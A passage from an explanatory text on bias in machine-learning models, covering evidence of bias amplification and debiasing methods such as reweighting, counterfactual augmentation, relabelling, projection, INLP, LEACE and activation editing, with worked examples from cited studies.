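Image generators seem to provide much stronger evidence of amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Seshadri, Singh and Elazar tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in training images whose captions named the occupation. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images.

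One objection is that this comparison uses the wrong training images. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. The prompts never state gender, so a prompt for "an engineer" resembles the captions that leave it out, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training data as a whole, but only 10 percent of those whose captions gave no gender. Women were also 10 percent of the engineers the generator produced, so it had not amplified the imbalance for engineers.

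Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were closer to the prompts.

| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All images whose captions name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions whose wording is most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

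The mismatch thus accounts for about two thirds of the original figure. The rest depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of", and only the smaller figure could be due to chance.

When the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification almost vanished, at 0.68 points. This was partly because many of the captions state the person's gender, which the generator followed 98 percent of the time. Without those captions, the figure was 2.05 points. Even the remaining captions often describe clothing or activities that hint at gender, which leaves the model less room to exaggerate. Most users write short, vague prompts, so they see the full skew, whatever its cause.

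The objection doesn't apply to the image-labelling experiments. Zhao's and Hall's teams tested their programs on the same kind of images as they had used for training, so there was no mismatch to correct. It can't explain all amplification in generators either. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small generators on data with a known skew, such as handwritten digits that mostly appeared on a matching background colour, and used the same labels in training and generation. They then varied only the settings for producing images. One of these, the guidance scale w, controls how strongly the label steers the picture:

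guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the label − w × prediction without it

At low values of the guidance strength w, and with few generation steps, the pictures were less skewed than the training data. At high values they were more skewed, because strong guidance makes each picture more like the typical example of its label. For the prompt "lawyer" in Stable Diffusion 2.1, using more steps raised the share of pictures that matched the gender stereotype from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. Part of the skew therefore depends on settings that someone chooses after training, like the cut-off in a classifier.

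Much of the skew in these models comes from their training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the apparent gender of about 200 million people in a widely used training set. A straight-line formula based on how often each gender appeared with a given term predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This doesn't rule out amplification. If a model's output always had 1.5 times the skew of its training data, the data would still predict the output skew perfectly.

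### Language models

With text it is harder to say what a model's output should be compared with. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of the language model BERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same answers gave an amplification of 0.137 when compared with an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 when compared with the text of Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 when compared with US labour statistics.

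*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, *Nature*, 2025) compares its findings with the US census, which shows no systematic age difference between working men and women. Yet women looked younger than men in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, and nine language models also associated women with youth. The researchers then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using male and female names chosen to suggest similar ages. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.92 years less experience. When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, it rated older applicants higher, and each additional year of age added only 0.04 points more for men than for women.

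The study shows a distortion of reality, but its results aren't enough to determine how much of it the language model added. The age gap was already in the online material, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure it in the model's training data. Guilbeault and colleagues use "amplify" in a broader sense that also covers the influence of Google image searches on people's beliefs.

The same difficulty weakens a stronger claim by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026). *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases of their training data and of the people who wrote it, so cleaner data won't be enough. One of the works it cites is a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. As Roos and colleagues point out, that study compared the pictures with real-world statistics, which can't show whether the generators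 amplified the bias in their training data or copied it faithfully. Thaler and colleagues (2026), summarised in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), provide more direct evidence. They traced links between gender and occupation from a public text collection into OLMo-7B, a model trained on it, and found them stronger in the model's output than in the text.

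Marin-Llobet and colleagues have a stronger case when they discuss preferences that the data probably never contained. They cite experiments in which language models favoured text written by language models over text written by people, and others in which models came to prefer some unfamiliar social groups to others even though the candidates were equally good. "Amplification" is the wrong word for these cases, since there was no earlier skew to enlarge.

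Post-training can produce shifts that are hard to trace to the data. Gadhia and colleagues studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions. They prompted four versions to write a total of 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times after training on tasks with automatic checks. If half of the base model's characters had been women, the final increase would have raised their share to 76 percent. Yet the fine-tuning data had only a 7.7 percent surplus of female words and linked most of the 15 occupations mainly with men. The base model's stereotypes about individual occupations also remained after the shift. Word counts may miss subtler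 patterns in the data, however, and some of the first increase could be due to the prompt, which was worded differently for the base model.

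## Correcting the training data and the labels

When a model has copied or exaggerated a pattern in its data, developers can change the data and retrain the model. They can add examples, change how much each one counts, rewrite or delete some, or correct the labels. These corrections address different faults, so the wrong correction can leave the bias in place or make it worse.

### Collecting, rebalancing and reweighting

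If a group is missing from the data, the direct remedy is to collect more cases, but good examples can be hard to find. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 text collections for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In one collection, their software found it in only 0.007 percent of documents. Native speakers then read samples from C4, a large collection of web text, and judged 51 percent of the texts with features of the dialect unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Transcripts of everyday conversation would be better training material, but few are online.

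More data of the same kind also won't help if every group is present but one has far fewer favourable labels. Suppose the hiring company has records of 100 applicants. In group A, 36 of 60 have a favourable label (60 percent), and in group B, 12 of 40 do (30 percent). The overall rate is 48 percent. If group and label were unrelated, both groups would have that rate, which would mean 28.8 people in A and 19.2 in B. A developer can rebalance the data by copying some records and dropping others until the numbers are close to these.

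Reweighting has the same effect without copying or dropping anything. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record a weight that depends on its group s and label y:

w(s, y) = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and label if the two were unrelated. The bottom is the actual share.

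| Group and label | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| A, negative | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| B, positive | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| B, negative | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

The weighted positive rate is now 48 percent in both groups (28.8 of 60 and 19.2 of 40). During training, the algorithm multiplies each record's error by its weight, so a mistake about a successful member of B counts twice as much as one about a successful member of A.

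Kamiran and Calders tried such corrections on US census data, using it to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted high incomes for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Rebalancing the data by copying and dropping cases, starting with borderline ones, reduced the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 percent. Reweighting and random rebalancing generally gave a worse combination of accuracy and equality.

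A gap can remain after reweighting because the weights apply only to the training data. Suppose the company's records include a skills test whose result matches the label in every case. The model will learn to rely on the test whatever the weights are. Given new applicants like the old ones, it will still select 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B. Anyone who uses reweighting, as the city of Amsterdam did for a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation, therefore has to measure the gap again in the finished model's decisions.

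Reweighting also assumes that every label is correct. If recruiters rejected some capable members of B, those people are still labeled unsuitable, and the weights can't be used to identify them. It can't help either if the label measures the wrong thing, such as how long someone stayed in a job when the company wants to know how well they did it.

### Swapping group terms in text

The text used to train a language model has no column that records group and no single label to correct, so developers often use counterfactual data augmentation. They find sentences that mention a group, swap the group terms and add the new sentences to the data. In an example from *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025), "the guy programmed at his computer" becomes "the woman programmed at her computer". Paired tests for bias use the same kind of swap, but here the model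 trains on the sentences. Since the two sentences differ only in gender, training on both doesn't teach the model to associate programming with men.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), an experiment with small language models, provides the best evidence that the swap itself matters. Adding a swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term made the training text about 59 percent larger. The extra text alone might have changed the results, so the researchers also trained a model with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates added instead. The swapped text prevented the steady growth in bias otherwise seen during training, while the duplicates reduced bias only slightly. Both additions slowed the learning of some language skills at first. With longer training, the model that learned from swapped text came close to normal performance, and repeated runs gave similar results.

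Replacing text can also reduce bias. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes an experiment that changed the gender of pronouns in training documents about stereotypically male or female professions. This narrowed the gap between how well models handled sentences that fit a stereotype and how well they handled sentences that contradicted it. The gap narrowed at both model sizes tested, and it narrowed more in the larger model, which had 1 billion weights and had been more biased to begin with. Leading commercial models are far larger, so these results don't show how well the method would work for them.

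Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often correct a finished model instead. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested one such correction as a comparison for their own method, further training four existing models on StereoSet's anti-stereotypical sentences. Unlike the balanced text used in ordinary counterfactual augmentation, these sentences all lean one way. On other StereoSet items, where 50 is the ideal score, Llama 3 8B improved from 67.7 to 55.2 and Mistral 7B from 65.2 to 47.6.

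The improvement on StereoSet carried over poorly to CrowS-Pairs, another test in which a model chooses between a stereotypical sentence and a contrasting one. Mistral's score for religion rose from 69.5 to 71.4, further from the ideal of 50. Llama's score for gender fell from 60.3 to 40.1, leaving it almost as far from 50 as before, but in the opposite direction.

Rewording examples without balancing the groups has weaker support. In *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models*, Kazi, Inani and colleagues (2025) trained models on CrowS-Pairs items, either original or paraphrased, and tested them on StereoSet. When trained on paraphrases, GPT-3.5 chose the stereotype more often in all four categories, while the smaller DistilBERT chose it less often in all four. Both results are weak evidence because the training sets contained only eight items for each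 type of bias.

Swapping group terms works best when the term has a clear counterpart, as "he" does, and the sentence still makes sense afterwards. The rest of the text stays the same. For example, adding copies of résumés with the names swapped weakens any link between career breaks and sex, but the model can still give lower scores to everyone who has had a break.

### How filtering can add bias

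Developers also delete material they don't want a model to learn from. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how filters for violent and sexual images had made an image generator more biased. OpenAI trained one model on the full dataset and another on the filtered one. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced almost only images of men. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the filters themselves might be biased.

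The company corrected this by reweighting. In its simplified example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Giving each remaining dog twice the weight restores the balance. The real images had no such categories, so OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset and used its answer to set the weight:

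weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a 0.8 probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The kinds of images that the filters had often removed therefore counted for more. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 percent of their original values, and the generator behaved much more like the one trained on unfiltered data.

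This repair restored the original dataset's bias instead of removing it. OpenAI explicitly said that this work did not address the original bias. It later added a technique outside the training data for prompts that specify no race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were then 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

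The filters had also been too strict, removing about 5 percent of the dataset even though most of those images broke no rule. OpenAI loosened its sexual-content filters for the next version of the generator. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

Text filters can remove a dialect in much the same way. C4's developers deleted every page that contained a word on a block list. Figures from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those their software identified as African American Language. The second figure is rough because the software often made mistakes. In every range of the software's scores that native speakers checked, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. As its makers intended, the list also removed many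 texts that these speakers considered stereotypical, although they seldom agreed on which texts those were.

Newer filters, which use trained models instead of word lists, have a similar problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web pages, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Filters can also remove other groups' text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) cites evidence that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text, and *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that two studies from 2021 found a similar loss of mentions of minority identities.

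Filtering training data can also make a model worse at recognising the material that was removed. In experiments from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models trained without toxic text produced less of it but were worse at identifying it. A developer who wants a model to moderate online discussions may therefore need to keep toxic text and label it correctly.

### Correcting biased labels

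Kamiran and Calders proposed a simple way to relabel data, which they call massaging. The developer first trains a model to rank everyone by how likely they are to have a positive label. They then change the highest-ranked negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive and the same number of the lowest-ranked positives in the other group to negative. The number of changes needed in each group is

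M = (difference in positive rates) × (size of A) × (size of B) / (total)

For the 100 applicants, M is 0.30 × 60 × 40 / 100 = 7.2, which rounds up to 8. Group A would then have 28 positives among 60 people, and group B 20 among 40. In the census experiment, massaging generally gave a better combination of accuracy and equality than reweighting. But massaging changes labels to make the rates match, without evidence about whether a particular person was misjudged.

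Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, looked for signs of wrong labels in the text of about 86,000 tweets. People had labelled the tweets as toxic or not without seeing who wrote them or the conversations they came from. Inoffensive tweets in African American English were often labelled toxic. The team assumed that a tweet should have the same label in either dialect and used GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate toxic-labelled tweets into the English associated with white Americans. If a classifier found the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. They changed 954 of 8,260 labels this way. When they checked 50 of the changes by hand, they agreed with 84 percent on average.

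They then compared a model trained on the new labels with models that used automated debiasing. One automated method changed the training objective to make the model rely less on dialect. Others kept only a third of the data, either by dropping examples whose labels simple programs could predict or by keeping those that were hardest for the model to classify. The researchers also ran each model on tweets by people whose race was known.

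| Training method | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Objective that discounts dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| Predictable examples dropped | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| New labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

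Relabelling gave the best result on both the false positive rate and the gap between Black and white authors. Some of the smaller differences mean little, since training on a random third of the data without debiasing gave a gap of 5.0 points. The comparison also assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

The experiment shows why a developer shouldn't judge corrected data only by how weakly group and label are correlated. The correlation between African American English and a toxic label was 0.41 in the original data, 0.35 after relabelling and 0.29 in the hardest third. Yet training on the relabelled data produced a less biased model than training on the hardest third, even though the correlation was weaker in the hardest third.

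Relabelling seemed to reduce accuracy slightly, as the F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6 out of 100. However, the test data still had the old labels, so a model could lose points for correctly accepting a harmless tweet. Zhou and colleagues strongly advised against using their translation method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English and could produce toxic language. They recommended that speakers of the dialect do the labelling. An employer could similarly ask several assessors to review old applications with the names removed.

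### Choosing what to predict

Accurate labels can still lead to bias if they record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program didn't use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, on the assumption that people with higher costs needed more help.

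The researchers compared its scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If the algorithm had ranked equally ill patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5 percent of those above the threshold instead of 17.7 percent.

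The cause was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an audit against the program's own label would have found almost nothing wrong.

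Reweighting would probably have made the bias worse. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, so their average costs were higher even though less was spent on them at each level of illness. With "high cost" as the positive label, the formula would have given high-cost Black patients a weight below 1, which would tend to lower the scores of people whose needs the program already underestimated.

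Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different labels and compared the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
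| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones, so whether it counts as less accurate depends on whether the health system is trying to predict cost or illness. Doctors could enrol patients with lower scores, but they corrected only a small part of the original bias. Black patients were 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

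When the researchers contacted the program's maker, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced cost with a label that combined cost and health, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. In October 2019 they were planning to build improved health measures into a future version. Health measures can also have gaps, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

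## Removing group information from inside the model

A model can infer an applicant's group from proxies even with corrected training data, so some developers try to remove that information from the model's internal calculations. A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. Usually no single activation represents sex or race, but a weighted sum of many activations can reveal either one, and the weights in that sum define a direction.

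Suppose a network represents an applicant as the vector v = (2, 1), and the direction is u = (0.6, 0.8). The applicant's score along u is the dot product v·u = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If men tend to have high scores and women low ones, later layers can use the score in place of the applicant's sex.

Changing these numbers can change a language model's output. In an example in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), a model described an imaginary patient as a 42-year-old woman. When the researchers replaced some middle-layer activations with amplified activations for the word "male", the model described a 45-year-old man instead, and the rest of the description hardly changed.

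### Projection and the word-embedding debate

Much of this work began with word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding made from Google News with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting the numbers for "woman" from those for "man" gave nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

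The team took word pairs such as "she" and "he", calculated their differences and found the main direction these had in common. They then removed that direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". This operation is called projection:

v' = v − (v·u)u

Here u has length 1. In the example above, v' = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its score along u is 0. The method also placed neutral words at equal distances from the two words in each gendered pair. It left words like "father" alone because gender is part of their meaning. In tests with crowd workers, the edited embedding produced far fewer stereotypes and remained about as useful as before.

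Three years later, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the bias was still there. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men in the original embedding and the 500 that had leaned most towards women. A program that sorted the edited words into two clusters, without any information about gender, matched the original lean for 92.5 percent of them, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 edited words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original lean with 88.9 percent accuracy, compared with 98.3 percent before. Accuracy was higher, at 96.5 percent, for a rival method that tried to gather gender into one removable number during training.

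Projection changed each word's position relative to "he" and "she" but barely changed its position relative to other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé classifier could learn to mark down that whole cluster without using any openly gendered word.

These percentages apply to the most strongly gendered words, so they overstate how much gender information remains in a typical word. Some of the clustering is also legitimate. Bolukbasi and colleagues had pointed out that "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male but are similar for reasons unrelated to gender. The experiments show that a later model could still discriminate, but not that it would.

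### Training against an adversary

Developers can also try to keep the attribute out of the activations during training. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a predictor together with an adversary, a second model that learns to infer the protected attribute. In the version that Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested, an encoder h turns a text x into activations. From these, a classifier c predicts the task label y and an adversary a predicts the attribute z. Each round of training has three steps:

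1. The classifier and the adversary make their predictions from the same activations.
2. Each of them adjusts its own weights to reduce its error.
3. The encoder's weights change in whatever way lowers the classifier's error and raises the adversary's.

The encoder and classifier together minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(a(h(x)), z)

where L measures error and λ sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with doing the task well.

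Elazar and Goldberg applied this to tweets. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing. They then froze the encoder and used its activations to train a new classifier with the same design as the adversary.

| Task and hidden attribute | New classifier's accuracy after ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
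| Whether a tweet mentions another user, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether a tweet mentions another user, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's failure suggested. This is probably because the encoder keeps changing during training, so the adversary never learns any one version well. Larger adversaries and groups of several adversaries helped, but none removed all of the information. Developers using this method should therefore test the finished encoder with a newly trained classifier.

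### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the two ideas. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns from data which directions to remove and then removes them by projection:

1. Train a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off, to predict the group.
2. Use projection to remove the direction it relied on.
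3. Train a new linear classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

On word embeddings, ten rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying a word's gender lean from 100 to 54.4 percent, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3 percent. Removing ten directions based on hand-picked pairs such as "mother" and "father" only reduced accuracy to 80.7 percent, so the embeddings encoded gender in many directions that people would not have thought to look for. Even after all 35 rounds, a small neural network could identify the lean with 85.0 percent accuracy, because it can use patterns that no single weighted sum captures.

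INLP also made decisions more equal, but less accurate. Ravfogel and colleagues used activations from the language model BERT to predict people's professions from 393,423 online biographies. For each profession, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the men and the women in it. The typical gap fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

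INLP reduced accuracy more when group and label were strongly linked. In one test, speakers of African American English had written 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones. INLP cut the gap from 45 to 15 points, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 percent.

Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues reported in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' average activations hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the embedding less.

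### What LEACE guarantees

A linear predictor can use a model's activations to help predict the group if and only if the average activations differ between groups. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves this for activations X and group Z. If every group has the same mean, so that E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every group i, then no linear predictor b + WX of the group has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for every non-negative loss that is convex in the prediction. Conversely, if no linear predictor does better than the best constant prediction under any such loss, the means must be equal.

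A loss, such as squared error, is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their separate losses. The proof replaces each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group, which can't increase the expected loss. With a linear predictor, a group's average prediction is the prediction for its average activations. If all groups have the same average activations, the replacement gives everyone the same prediction, so some constant prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor.

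LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible, as measured by average squared distance:

1. Subtract the overall mean, then rescale the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. The matrix S does the rescaling.
2. Use a projection matrix P to pick out the part that is correlated with the group.
3. Undo the rescaling with S⁺ and subtract that part from the original activations.

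r(x) = x − S⁺PS(x − E[X])

With two groups, this removes only one direction.

A simple case shows the limit of LEACE's guarantee. Suppose an activation is +1 for half of group A, −1 for the other half and 0 for everyone in group B. Both groups have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But the absolute value is 1 for everyone in A and 0 for everyone in B, so it reveals the group perfectly, and later layers of a neural network can easily compute it.

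Equal means don't ensure equal selection rates either. If a company used this activation as a score and invited everyone above 0.5, it would invite half of group A and nobody from group B. The theorem still holds, because it applies to convex losses, and counting wrong yes-or-no answers isn't one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns about rankings. For example, if nine of ten people in group A score 1 and the tenth scores −9, their average is 0, but nine of them rank above everyone in a group whose members all score 0.

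In the biography task, LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women from 19.8 to 8.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 15.8 points. One possible reason is that the guarantee covers the population as a whole, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted that gender can be undetectable in the activations across all biographies and still be detectable among nurses.

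Hiding an attribute from nonlinear models is harder than hiding it from linear ones, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) called it largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) presented a method that gradually removes nonlinear traces of the attribute and measures how much useful information is lost in the process. The loss was smaller with activations from more capable models.

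*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) gives conditions under which erasure is complete. The edited activations must be statistically independent of the attribute, and the system must be able to reconstruct the original activations perfectly. A developer still has to check how closely a trained system meets these conditions.

### Moving activations to a neutral midpoint

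Projection can also damage a model by setting a component to zero when zero is an unusual value for it. Suppose the average score along u is 10 for one group and 14 for the other. Projection moves everyone to 0, a value that later layers may never have encountered in training. Affine editing moves everyone to the midpoint, 12:

b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u)

v' = v − (v·u − b)u

m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average activations. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, estimated such directions for race and gender from artificial examples. In a résumé-screening experiment, they applied the edit in every layer and to every word fragment the model processed. Google's Gemma 3 models could not give valid answers when the components were set to zero, but they kept working when the components were moved to the midpoint.

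### Why an edit may fail in a new setting

How a model stores an attribute determines whether a direction found in one task works in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched two small language models for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry race. The models made admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested their race.

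To find the subspace, the researchers copied part of the activations from one applicant's run into another's. They adjusted which part they copied until the decision changed as it would if they had swapped the names. For Gemma 2B, the best subspaces gave the expected decision in about 85 percent of test cases. These subspaces had 500 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions, so race was not stored in a single direction.

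The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in this subspace with the average across applicants. Their bias score measures how much decisions vary by race among applicants with identical qualifications, from 0 (not at all) to 50. Averaging reduced Gemma's score by 37 to 57 percent on the tasks where they had found the subspaces. They also tried the admissions subspace in other settings.

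| Setting | Bias score before and after | Acceptance rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, own subspace | 13.5 → 5.8 | 55% → 60% |
| Hiring, own subspace | 8.6 → 5.3 | 64% → 67% |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions with race stated openly | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

The subspace carried over from admissions to hiring but not to a bulleted list, where the bias score improved only because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole layer worked about as well, so the improvement is weak evidence about the subspace. Removing the hiring subspace by projection gave a perfect bias score of 0 because Gemma rejected every applicant. Results were weaker for the other model, Llama 3.2 3B, where averaging reduced bias by 32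 percent in admissions but failed in hiring.

*Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with pruning, which means deleting parts of a model. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B for advice, such as how much to offer for a car, and varied the seller's name. For ten products with large gaps, the model's suggested offers averaged 0.59 standard deviations lower when the seller had a name associated with Black Americans.

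The team scored each neuron, a unit that produces one activation, by how much it contributed to the answer. They then set to zero the neurons that ranked in the top 40 percent for Black-associated names but outside the top 35 percent for white-associated names. They chose these neurons in three ways and tested each choice on the product prompts.

| Source of the pruned neurons | Remaining gap in standard deviations |
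|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 |
| The same product prompt | +0.07 |
| Neurons shared by the other nine product prompts | −0.20 |
| Neurons shared by nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words, followed the same pattern but worked less well. With heads chosen from the other contexts, the gap hardly changed (−0.57).

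Only 12 to 16 percent of the neurons flagged in each of the other prompts were also flagged for a given product. The overlap should have been much larger if one general "race" component caused the bias. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model stores racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific associations. For example, a low offer for a car may depend on associations with prices and wealth that have no role in advice about hobbies.

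The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat, because requiring neurons to be shared across contexts also meant pruning fewer of them. At least 98 percent of answers stayed within the model's original price range, but the test didn't measure whether pruning damaged other abilities.

### Changes to the weights and changes at run time

These methods differ in whether they alter the model permanently.

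| Method | What changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The model's weights | During training |
| Projection of word embeddings | The stored numbers for each word | Once, after training |
| INLP and LEACE | Activations, though developers may also retrain later layers | Each time the model runs |
| Affine editing and race averaging | Activations only | Each time the model runs |
| Pruning | Neurons or attention heads, set to zero | Once, after training |

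A run-time edit isn't training-time debiasing in the strict sense, because it leaves the weights unchanged and the bias returns if someone runs the model without the edit. A developer can sometimes make a linear edit permanent by merging it into the next layer's weights. All of these methods require access to the model's activations or weights, which an employer using another firm's model usually doesn't have.

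### When the attribute is relevant

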